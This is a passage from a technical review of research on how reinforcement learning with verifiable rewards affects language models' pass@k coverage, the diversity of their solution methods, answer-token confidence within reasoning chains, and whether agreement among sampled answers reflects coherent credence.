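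The curves had the same shape in all three fields. The trained model had higher coverage at $k = 1$, but the base model's coverage rose faster as $k$ grew and overtook the trained model's at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

To see how this develops during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on those problems, 821 others from the same source, and MATH-500.

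| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-sample accuracy kept rising while coverage at 256 samples fell, but the losses were much smaller than the gains. On MATH-500, accuracy more than doubled, and the final drop in coverage was four questions out of 500.

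Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large $k$, but some of their results don't fit this. At step 150, the trained model still had slightly higher coverage on MATH-500 than the base model. Models trained with each of the six algorithms they compared were also ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 samples, and the one trained with Reinforce++ was ahead on the other two sets as well. These leads are about one percentage point or less, so a fairer summary is that coverage at 256 samples hardly changed at first and then declined with further training.

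Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the 23. Some of the four losses may be due to chance, because a second batch of samples from the base model could also miss problems it rarely solves. On a group of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. They also found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's reasoning chains, though they tested this on only two problems.

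The lower randomness of the trained model's output explains only part of its lost coverage. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved coverage slightly, but coverage stayed below the base model's. In one run, adding a small KL penalty to the training left single-sample accuracy about the same and made coverage at 128 samples much worse.

### Two questions behind the crossing curves

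The curves can cross even if training has a simple effect on each question. Suppose a test has two questions, and the base model answers the first correctly with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Samples per question | Base: first question | Base: second | Base: mean | Trained: first question | Trained: second | Trained: mean |
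|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 256 | about 1 | 0.994 | 0.997 | about 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training almost triples mean accuracy on a single sample but halves coverage at 256 samples. The base model has higher coverage from seven samples on. With 256 samples, its low accuracy on the first question no longer matters, and it covers the second through a solution that it finds once in 50 attempts.

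The assumption of zero is extreme, and 256 samples can't show that a probability is exactly zero. If training had lowered the second probability from 0.02 to 0.001, the trained model would produce no correct sample in about 77% of batches of 256. It would still solve the question about once in a thousand attempts, so the trained model may still be able to solve an "unsolved" question in these studies, only less often.

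The loss on the second question would hardly affect a majority vote, because a correct answer with probability 0.02 wins a large vote only if every wrong answer is less likely than that. A base model's extra coverage is therefore useful mainly to someone with a program that can check each sample. Without such a program, the gain on the first question matters more, because an answer with probability 0.90 wins a large vote, while one with probability 0.30 may lose.

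### The dispute over coverage

Some of the base model's coverage could come from luck. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time, and a base model with more scattered answers would benefit more from this than a trained one. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out luck by reading the chains behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound chain for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and had at least one sound chain for 23. On AIME 2024, they could judge only six problems for the base model, five of which had a sound chain. The same crossing pattern appeared in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, although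 it may explain a good part of it on AIME.

A related objection is that a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning even when it is not a pure guess. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample only if a language model also judges the steps in its chain to be correct. According to *BODHI* by Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), RLVR made valid chains more common, but the results for mathematics at large $k$ were mixed. If only a quarter of the base model's correct samples on the second question above had sound reasoning, counting only those would lower its coverage at 256 samples from 0.994 to 0.72. Yue and colleagues' hand check shows that the base model can produce at least one sound chain for most hard problems, but it does not measure how coverage would change if only sound chains counted.

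The training may also have been too short or too repetitive. *ProRL* (2025) claims in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Coverage fell in Yue and colleagues' longest run, but the model saw 128 problems per step from a set of only 2,000, so by step 450 it had gone through the set almost 29 times. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to overtraining, and so much repetition could well reduce diversity. Yue and colleagues' run can't show what happens when a model trains for a long time on a steady supply of new problems, and they leave open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond its base.

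Other researchers have changed the training method to keep more variety. The simplest way is to add a reward for entropy, but this encourages useless variation as well as useful variation. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that training collapsed faster with an entropy bonus than without one. The bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" more likely, while the useful rare words were ones like "wait" and "perhaps" that start a new line of reasoning. Their method ignores the least likely tokens as noise and protects the remaining rare ones, which kept a 32-billion-parameter model training stably for 3,000 steps. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports that an entropy bonus lowers correctness. Its method gives extra reward only to correct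 chains, and more to those that were unlikely under the base model.

Lochab and colleagues targeted the cause that the narrowing formula suggests. They kept the total reward for correct samples the same but gave more of it to the less common ones. Compared with standard GRPO, this raised average coverage at 64 samples by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in three models. Single-sample accuracy was almost unchanged in two of them and fell by 2 points in the third. The largest gain on a single test, from 43.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems. These comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show that the new method matches the base model's coverage at large $k$. The results suggest that a good part of the narrowing comes from how GRPO distributes its updates, and that other ways of rewarding correct answers would cause less of it.

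### Which decisions the training adds

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a trained model's output are responsible for its higher accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-sample accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they used both models to write a single chain, comparing each model's most likely token at every position. If the two tokens differed, the next token came from the trained model. Otherwise, it was sampled from the base model.

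The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combined system reached 18.4% accuracy, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. That 4% is about 250 tokens in a typical chain, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Chains from the combined system were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

The trained model almost always began with the token "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that token raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which produced about a third of the full gain. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points. When the software instead used the base model's own most likely token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.7%, so most of the later gain came from the trained model's choices rather than from sampling less.

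The trained model seems to have learned more than to stop and check its work. It wrote "Wait" nearly six times per chain and the base model almost never did, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's chains cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful chains from the combined system, about three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, although they did not test this directly.

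The same experiment bears on the dispute over coverage:

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappeared at 256 samples, as in many of Yue and colleagues' curves. The combined system kept nearly all of the trained model's gain at one sample and solved more problems than the trained model at 256 samples, though its lead over the base model at 256 could be due to chance. Running the trained model on 92% of attempts and the base model on the rest did not have the same effect, and neither did changing the trained model's temperature.

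Higher accuracy on a single sample therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, because most of the useful decisions can still be made when the output is more varied. The result does not show that training created abilities the base model lacked. The combined system is a third way of producing text, alongside the base and trained models, and 256 samples can't show everything that any of the three could write. The combined system also runs two models at every step, so equal numbers of samples don't take equal amounts of computation.

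### Fewer answers or fewer methods

A model's samples can become less varied in two ways. They may give fewer different final answers, or they may reach the same answer by fewer methods. Majority voting depends only on the final answers. In Wang and colleagues' bicycle problem, two different methods led to the correct answer, 25. If training removed one method and the other took over its share of the samples, the voting results would stay the same.

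Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the samples reach it by different methods, because a mistake in one method is unlikely to affect the others. A mistake in a method that every sample uses can affect them all. If training reduces the variety of methods, agreement could stay the same but become a weaker sign of correctness.

The narrowing formula is about methods. On a question with one correct answer, strategies A and B both end in that answer, so a shift from B to A changes no votes. Lochab and colleagues measured the diversity of methods as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. It averaged 0.18 under standard GRPO, 0.22 under their method and 0.15 with an entropy bonus, so more randomness in the wording did not mean more ways of solving the problem.

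To study methods in more detail, Saha and colleagues collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 AIME questions from a range of strong models, keeping only those with the correct final answer. A language model split each solution into steps and merged steps with the same meaning, so the solutions to each question formed a tree. Two solutions share a path in the tree until their arguments differ.

At a branch, the researchers took the text so far and two possible continuations, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and asked how strongly a model preferred one over the other. They averaged the log-probability of each continuation over its tokens, giving $S_1$ and $S_2$, and turned the averages into two shares:

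$$P_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}, \qquad P_2 = 1 - P_1$$

The entropy of the two shares is highest when the model is indifferent and falls as its preference grows. The measure is a proxy that understates how one-sided actual sampling can be. If the averages are −0.5 and −0.9, the shares are about 60% and 40%, but if each continuation is 100 tokens long, the model would be $e^{40}$ times as likely to write the first as the second.

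Saha and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. In all four model families, the RLVR version had lower entropy between continuations that made different arguments. It also had lower entropy between different wordings of the same argument, clearly so in three families. The difference was larger for arguments than for wordings in three of the four, although for Qwen3-8B this could be chance. The narrowing therefore affects arguments as well as style. However, the researchers added RLVR to the distilled model itself in only two families, and the results don't show how the base model's methods compare.

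They then had the models in those two families write their own continuations, 128 from each of 200 starting points. With RLVR, the most common argument's share of the samples rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Gemma 3 12B, and the number of different arguments fell by about 2 and 8, respectively. The main text doesn't mention checking whether these continuations were correct, so some of the lost arguments may have been bad ones.

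Mazes give a cleaner test, because a program can tell which moves are legal. At temperature 1, a distilled Qwen3-8B model solved 7.6% of 500 mazes, and the version with RLVR solved 13.0%. When the software blocked moves into walls, the distilled model solved 62.6% and the RLVR model 39.2%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid illegal moves, and once both models had that advantage, the distilled one did better. This is consistent with RLVR also having made some useful legal routes too rare. Even if the RLVR model considered fewer routes, it was better at leaving bad ones. In dead ends, it turned back with an average probability of 15%, against less than 1% for the distilled model. It also recovered more often when the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematical solution.

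### Whether wrong answers agree more

None of these results shows that RLVR makes a model's wrong answers match each other. Coverage falls when correct answers become too rare to appear in the samples, whether or not the wrong answers match. The trees in *BODHI* contain only solutions with correct answers, so they can't show how wrong answers are distributed. Althoubi's two reasoning modes shared the same trained weights, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of training.

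The simple model of training even predicts the opposite. For a wrong strategy, the slope is $-\pi_i J$, so the logarithm of the ratio between two wrong strategies changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = -J\,(\pi_i - \pi_j)$$

Training penalizes the more common of two wrong answers more often, because the model samples it more often, so their frequencies move closer together. If this were the whole effect, wrong answers would scatter more on the questions the model trains on. On questions that it never answers correctly, $J$ is zero and nothing changes. But the formula ignores the fact that all questions share the same weights, and it doesn't cover new questions, where a habit learned on other questions could push every sample toward the same mistake.

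The closest measurement comes from Wilson and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems. One run rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded whichever answer was most common among 16 samples. In both runs, they tracked average agreement minus average accuracy. The difference is zero on a question where the most common answer is correct. On other questions, it is the most common answer's lead over the correct one, so the average shows how much weight the model puts on wrong answers that come out most common.

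This gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when training rewarded correct answers, but grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when it rewarded common answers. Directly rewarding agreement therefore strengthened wrong winners, while rewarding correctness did not increase their total weight. This evidence comes from only one model and about 20 training steps. The gap is also an average over all the questions, so it could stay level if wrong answers won on fewer questions but led by more on each. Wrong answers did win less often on MATH-500, where a vote over 64 samples was wrong on 25% of the questions before training with the correctness reward and on about 16% after it. If the same happened on the training problems, the remaining wrong winners must have led by more on average, perhaps only because those questions were the hardest.

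The drop in wrong votes also shows that training can turn a negative truth margin into a positive one, which extra samples can't do. Wilson and colleagues counted these changes in the run that rewarded common answers. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong winner at the start, and 13 of those had a correct winner after 20 training steps, although the model had not trained on these problems.

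Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that in 16 samples on an AIME problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the trained model 8.0. The trained model also gave fewer wrong answers, which tends to reduce the number of different answers. Subtracting the correct answer on the problems where it appeared leaves about 9.1 different wrong answers in 14.4 wrong samples for the base model and 7.6 in 12.9 for the trained one, or 0.63 and 0.59 different answers per wrong sample. This ratio would normally rise with fewer wrong samples, because fewer samples contain fewer repeats. Its small decline hints that wrong answers coincided slightly more after training, but the evidence is weak because some samples may have had no final answer.

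The voting results suggest little change in how uniform the wrong answers were. Taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single one raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points for the base model, from 10.0% to 16.7%, and by 6.5 points for the trained model, from 19.3% to 25.8%. If training had made wrong answers much more uniform, voting should have helped the trained model less, unless some other change made up for it. With 120 problems, these gains could easily be off by a few points.

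There is little direct evidence on whether RLVR raises agreement on wrong answers, and it doesn't point clearly in either direction. A better test would compute the collision index for a model before and after training, using only questions that both versions get wrong several times. Zhang, Lu and colleagues drew 512 samples per problem from both of their models, which would be more than enough for this test if their records include the final answers.

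## When a single chain settles on its answer

Counting final answers shows how much a model's samples differ, but not how certain the model was while it wrote each one. A chain might leave the answer open until the last line or settle it halfway through. To find out, researchers cut a chain partway and let the model finish it several times, or they read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The results show that two chains on the same question can each leave the model almost certain of a different answer.

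### Resampling from each step

Bigelow and colleagues sampled completions from every token of a chain, which takes a lot of computation. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses less by sampling only at the end of each step. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one chain for each of 300 GSM8K problems, with about five steps per chain. After each step, the model finished the solution five times at temperature 0.7, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five answers in nats (using natural logarithms). If the completions split 3–2 after the first step, 4–1 after the second and 5–0 after the third, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 to 0. Zhao calls a chain monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 between steps, which includes this example and any chain whose completions agree from the first step onward.

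The 221 monotone chains, in which entropy never rose, were correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other 79, a gap of 21.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 34.3). Accuracy was 50.8% for chains with one rise in entropy and 28.6% for chains with more. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness. Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters but the size of the fall does not. A simpler explanation for why the size of the fall did not predict correctness is that a model that can already answer after one step has almost no entropy left to lose, so a small fall often means the question was easy.

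In theory, rises in entropy should be informative because, if the sampling settings stay the same, the average entropy over all possible next steps cannot exceed the current entropy. Suppose a model would end in A 90% of the time and in B 10% of the time, an entropy of 0.33 nats. The next step has an 80% chance of making A certain and a 20% chance of leaving A and B equally likely. The average entropy after the step is 0.14 nats, but it rises to 0.69 in a chain that takes the less likely branch. A rise therefore marks a step that made the final answer less certain. The limit on average entropy holds only approximately for Zhao's chains, because the model wrote them at a lower temperature than the completions.

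Five completions also give only a coarse measure of entropy. If the true probabilities stay at 90% and 10%, the measured entropy rises by chance between two given steps about 27% of the time. These false rises can't occur when the model is certain, so the test partly measures how hard the question is. After Zhao adjusted for question length, chain length and agreement among three full samples, monotone chains still had about 2.4 times the odds of being correct, but three samples are a rough measure of difficulty. Zhao also reports that the gap was the same for any tolerance below 0.10. This offers little reassurance because five answers can produce only seven different entropy values, and the closest two are 0.105 apart.

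The 21.9-point gap is probably too high for GSM8K. In a repeat with three random seeds, the gap ranged from 5.2 to 13.8 points. On all 1,319 problems, it was 11.5 points (93.2% against 81.7%). Those accuracies average about 90%, while the same model scored 63% on the 300 problems, so the two runs must have differed in more than size. The gap was larger on the harder MATH-500 problems (63.7% against 30.4%) and for another small model, Mistral-7B, on GSM8K (72.3% against 37.6%). The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the set-up.

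In the first experiment, 31% of the monotone chains were wrong, so a chain can settle steadily on a wrong answer. Resampling inside one chain had no clear advantage over ordinary voting. When Zhao voted over three full samples and kept the same share of questions, choosing those with the most agreement, accuracy was 70.6%. Voting used about 830 tokens per question, compared with about 1,500 for resampling.

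### The margin at the answer token

Token probabilities need no extra samples, but it matters where in the chain researchers measure them. Bahuguna first averaged the entropy of every token in a chain. Qwen2.5-7B's chains on GPQA Diamond averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. The average entropy was 0.2232 nats with the answer letter and 0.2237 without it, so the measure almost entirely reflected the surrounding prose.

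He then measured confidence at the answer letter itself. The answer-token margin is the log-probability of the chosen option minus that of the best alternative:

$$m = \ln P(\text{chosen option}) - \ln P(\text{best other option})$$

If the model gives C a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely answer 0.05, the odds are 18 to 1 and the margin is 2.9 nats. A margin of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

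Bahuguna found that the model was usually very sure of its answer even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. Their median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to 1, and at least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10 nats. A vote therefore couldn't use low confidence to give most of these samples less weight. Both figures are lower bounds because the provider returned probabilities for only five tokens at each position, which sometimes left out the rival options. Bahuguna had predicted 15 nats and 60% before testing the predictions on 69 questions he had not yet analyzed.

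Resampling only the answer letter at the end of such a chain would almost never change it, so the disagreement between samples must come from the text before that letter. The margin doesn't show whether the answer became fixed hundreds of tokens earlier or only when the chain stated its conclusion, a few words before the letter. The evidence also comes from a single model. Bahuguna sampled a second one, but 29% of its chains hit the token limit, and he did not score the rest because they were the ones that happened to finish quickly.

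### Across questions and within one question

When Bahuguna pooled the samples from all the questions, the margin carried some information about correctness. It was above 10 nats for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 9.9). But when he compared correct and wrong samples on the same question, the average difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to +2.1). He found no sign that, within a question, samples with larger margins were more likely to be right.

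A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each.

| Question | Correct samples | Wrong samples | Margin of every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 2 | 20 nats |
| Hard | 2 | 8 | 5 nats |

Over both questions, eight of the ten correct samples have the larger margin, but only two of the ten wrong ones do. The pooled AUROC is 0.80, but on either question alone it is 0.50, because correct and wrong samples have the same margin. A user can use the margin to judge which question the model is more likely to get right, but not to choose between the answers to one question, because weighting each vote by its margin would multiply all the votes on that question by the same number.

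Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models without long reasoning on multiple-choice questions. After a calibration step, the probability of the chosen letter separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. This need not conflict with Bahuguna's result. Kumaran took one answer per question, so his figures describe differences across questions, where Bahuguna also found a signal, though a weaker one.

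### Confidence after a long chain

Long reasoning can change how an answer's probability relates to its correctness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi fitted a linear formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including agreement, output length and the log-probability of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With the other five signals held fixed, a more confident answer was therefore more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely with it on. Qwen3-32B had negative weights in both modes (−0.080 off and −0.379 on), so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model.

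Althoubi suggests that once a long chain has settled on an answer, the probability of the answer token reflects how firmly the chain settled on it and is weak evidence of whether it is right. Bahuguna's margins are consistent with this, but the weights are only indirect evidence for it, because each weight depends on which other signals are in the formula. If agreement and length already account for most of the relationship between log-probability and correctness, log-probability can have a negative weight even though, on its own, a higher value would go with correct answers.

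Answer-token entropy was also unreliable in the same study. Its AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the benchmark. The entropy of the eight sampled final answers averaged an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 in every model. Both measures are called entropy, but answer-token entropy is computed at one position in one chain, while the entropy of the final answers measures how much they vary between chains.

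Kumaran found that the answer's probability became less useful in reasoning models too. In four of seven comparisons, asking the model how confident it was separated right from wrong answers better than the probability did. He attributes this to uncertainty being spread along the chain instead of concentrated at the answer token.

His study was mainly about a different problem, that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing there would be a second stage. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Over 46 comparisons with eight models, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for correctness. The probability of the answer showed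 no such difference.

Part of this gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, the rating perfectly predicts the choice to answer or withhold, however often it is wrong about the answer. Kumaran tested this explanation in the models without long reasoning by removing the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), so it seems to reflect a willingness to stand by an answer largely regardless of whether it is right. This conclusion assumes that the answer's probability captures most of the model's evidence about correctness.

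Measurements inside Gemma 4, an open Google model, support this. A simple classifier predicted the model's later choice from the activations just after the answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was about 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

Bahuguna and Kumaran use "commitment" differently. Bahuguna means that the text already written makes the final letter nearly certain, while Kumaran means that the model would give the answer to a user. A model could be committed in Bahuguna's sense and still say "I don't know" when asked.

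### Where in the chain the answer becomes fixed

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for the point of commitment in token probabilities. They calculated ten measures of uncertainty, such as mean and maximum entropy, over the first 128 tokens of each chain, then over longer stretches up to 2,048 tokens. For each stretch, they trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. When the classifier predicted failure better from an early stretch than from the whole chain, they took the end of that stretch as the commitment point and treated the later text as noise. They found a commitment point in 14 of the 23 combinations of model and question set they tested. In the other nine, the whole chain predicted failure best or about as well as any early stretch.

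The early stretch had a small advantage, averaging 0.013 on PR-AUC, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. For most of the 14 combinations, the confidence interval included zero. Thoria and colleagues cite the advantage in all 14 as strong evidence ($p = 6.1 \times 10^{-5}$), but this group includes only combinations that showed an advantage, so the test could not have failed. Trying several lengths and keeping the best also tends to produce a small advantage by chance.

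Bahuguna overstates this work by citing it as a direct observation of commitment. The method finds how much text is most useful for predicting errors across a whole set of questions, not when any particular chain settled. Predictions could also get worse with more text because averages over long stretches mostly reflect ordinary prose, which was the problem Bahuguna had with average entropy.

They also compared the uncertainty in one chain with agreement among 15 samples, using three models on GPQA Diamond. Uncertainty in one chain predicted errors with a PR-AUC of about 0.42, while agreement reached about 0.78. Combining the two raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 over agreement alone. Each gain could be due to chance, but all three models improved, as we would expect if the two signals carry partly different information.

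Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested whether a chain had settled on its answer. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. They ran this on five reasoning models and four sets of mathematics and science problems. On a set of science olympiad problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. The models reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, although the smallest difference was only 7.4 percentage points.

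On the olympiad problems, most of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers were not yet fixed three quarters of the way through. But on AIME 2025, the same model reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers, so many of those chains had probably settled by then. A wrong chain can apparently settle early or late, and its final answer may look equally certain either way.

Unlike Bahuguna's margin, this test separates correct from wrong samples on the same question, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other. Some of the difference between correct and wrong samples would appear even if the first 75% of the chain had no influence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.1. A fresh sample would match a correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. So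 the test partly measures the same thing as agreement. But GPT-OSS-120B's single-sample accuracy on the olympiad problems was only 34%, which suggests that its 66% reproduction rate depended on the part of the chain that was kept. Iwase and colleagues also found the difference on problems that a model usually got wrong.

### Certain chains and divided samples

A standard identity from information theory shows how certainty within chains relates to agreement between them. Let $A$ be the final answer and $R$ the text of a chain just before it. Then

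$$H(A) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(A \mid R)\bigr] + I(A; R)$$

The left side is the entropy of the answer distribution. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains within each chain, and the second, called mutual information, is the part of the entropy that comes from differences between chains.

For example, suppose a model's answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, matching the shares in the earlier example of ten samples. The total entropy is 1.69 bits. If each chain's answer is certain before its last token, all 1.69 bits come from differences between chains. If every chain instead still has those same four probabilities at that point, all 1.69 bits come from uncertainty within chains. Repeated sampling would produce the same counts in both cases. Bahuguna's margins suggest that Qwen2.5-7B is usually close to the first case.

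The identity also shows that the average uncertainty within chains can't exceed the total uncertainty, so if a model gives the same answer every time, its chains must also end certain of that answer. But chains that each end certain can still end in different answers. A user who sees one chain end in B with odds of millions to one can't tell from those odds whether the next chain will also end in B. Similarly, low agreement doesn't mean that the model was unsure at the end of any single chain. Whether the total or the within-chain uncertainty better represents what the model believes depends partly on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run.

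## Whether agreement expresses a coherent belief

If 40 samples all give the same answer, the count doesn't show whether the model is certain of it or considers it only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model's confidence on one question is consistent with its answers to related or reworded questions and with the bets it accepts. The strongest models behave in many ways as if they held degrees of belief, but there is little evidence that the frequencies of their sampled answers measure them.

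### Credence and answer frequency

An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1. Frank Ramsey measured it by the odds at which the agent would bet (Sumpter 2026, *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*). Someone with a credence of 0.6 in an answer would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is correct. Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and incoherent credences can lead to a sure loss. A person who paid 60 cents each for tickets on A and on "not A" would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened.

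Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, separate credence from the answer distribution. For a question $x$, let $c_x(a)$ be the model's credence that $a$ is correct and $g_x(a)$ the probability that a sample ends in $a$. Credence describes uncertainty about the world, while the answer distribution comes from random draws of tokens. Sampling faithfulness is the assumption that they are equal:

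$$g_x(a) = c_x(a) \quad \text{for every question } x \text{ and answer } a$$

Matta and colleagues point out that research on self-consistency usually relies on this assumption without stating it.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) had already questioned the same step. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 samples, researchers often infer a credence of about 0.95. But that frequency changes with the temperature, which the user chooses, while the model's credence presumably does not, so the frequency can match the credence at one setting at most. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, because training normally uses that setting. They argue that even then, nobody has described a mechanism that would make answer frequencies follow credences.

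Training on text pushes a model's answer frequencies to match how often people write each answer, which may differ from how well the evidence supports it. If 60% of the documents that raise a question answer it A and 40% answer it B, the model's prediction loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6. A model could in principle contain good evidence that most of the writers are mistaken and still reproduce their answers.

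### Why full agreement fits a moderate belief

Sampling faithfulness can also fail in an agent that is perfectly rational. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and answers A with probability $q$. By its own lights, its expected accuracy is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Expected accuracy is highest at $q = 1$. Answering A every time gives an expected accuracy of 60%, while answering A 60% of the time gives only 52%. An agent that cares only about being right will therefore give the same answer in every sample, even though it thinks that answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. With two possible answers, full agreement is consistent with any credence above 0.5 in the chosen answer, and with four, it is consistent with any credence above 0.25, as long as no other answer is more likely.

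The same arithmetic explains why voting can help a model whose sampling is faithful. If answers it holds with a credence of 0.6 are right 60% of the time, a single sample scores 52% on such questions and a large vote scores 60%. The vote does better because it selects the answer with the highest credence, which is the rational choice, while a single sample sometimes selects another. But the vote also hides the split among the samples, which was the only sign that the model's belief was moderate.

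Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can build this rule into the model. Suppose a group of training questions look alike to the model, and the correct answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. The average reward is 0.6 for always answering A and 0.52 for answering A 60% of the time and B 40%, so training favors full agreement, even apart from its tendency to strengthen strategies that are already common. The reward doesn't require the model's credence in A to rise above 0.6. If the model instead stated a probability for A and was rewarded by a suitable scoring rule, such as the Brier score, it would do best by stating 0.6.

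Disagreement also becomes harder to interpret. A rational agent with one fixed set of credences would split its answers between A and B only if it found them equally likely, since otherwise it would be more accurate to always choose the likelier one. When a model's samples split, randomness may have interfered with the choice, or different runs may have arrived at different credences.

### Four explanations of agreement

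A model's sampled answers can agree because it has a stable belief, but also because it tends to choose a certain answer position, shares a misconception with other models, or was trained in a way that narrowed its output without a matching rise in credence. Each explanation predicts different results when researchers change the question.

| Explanation | Rewording the question | Shuffling the options | Logically linked questions | Bets |
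|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable belief | Same answer | Same content under a new letter | Answers and confidence fit together | Accepts odds that match its credence |
| Answer-position habit | Same letter | Same letter, new content | No systematic fit | Odds accepted don't depend on the chosen content |
| Shared misconception | Same wrong answer | Same wrong content | Further errors that follow from the first | Backs the wrong answer |
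| Output narrowed by training | High agreement, perhaps on a different answer | High agreement, perhaps on different content | High agreement on each question, whether or not the answers fit | Refuses odds that its agreement would justify |

Shuffling the answer options is the best test for position bias, a model's tendency to favor options because of where they appear in the list. Ding found that GPT-4.1's winning answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of questions, which suggests that position bias matters on multiple-choice tests. It can't explain agreement on open questions, which have no options.

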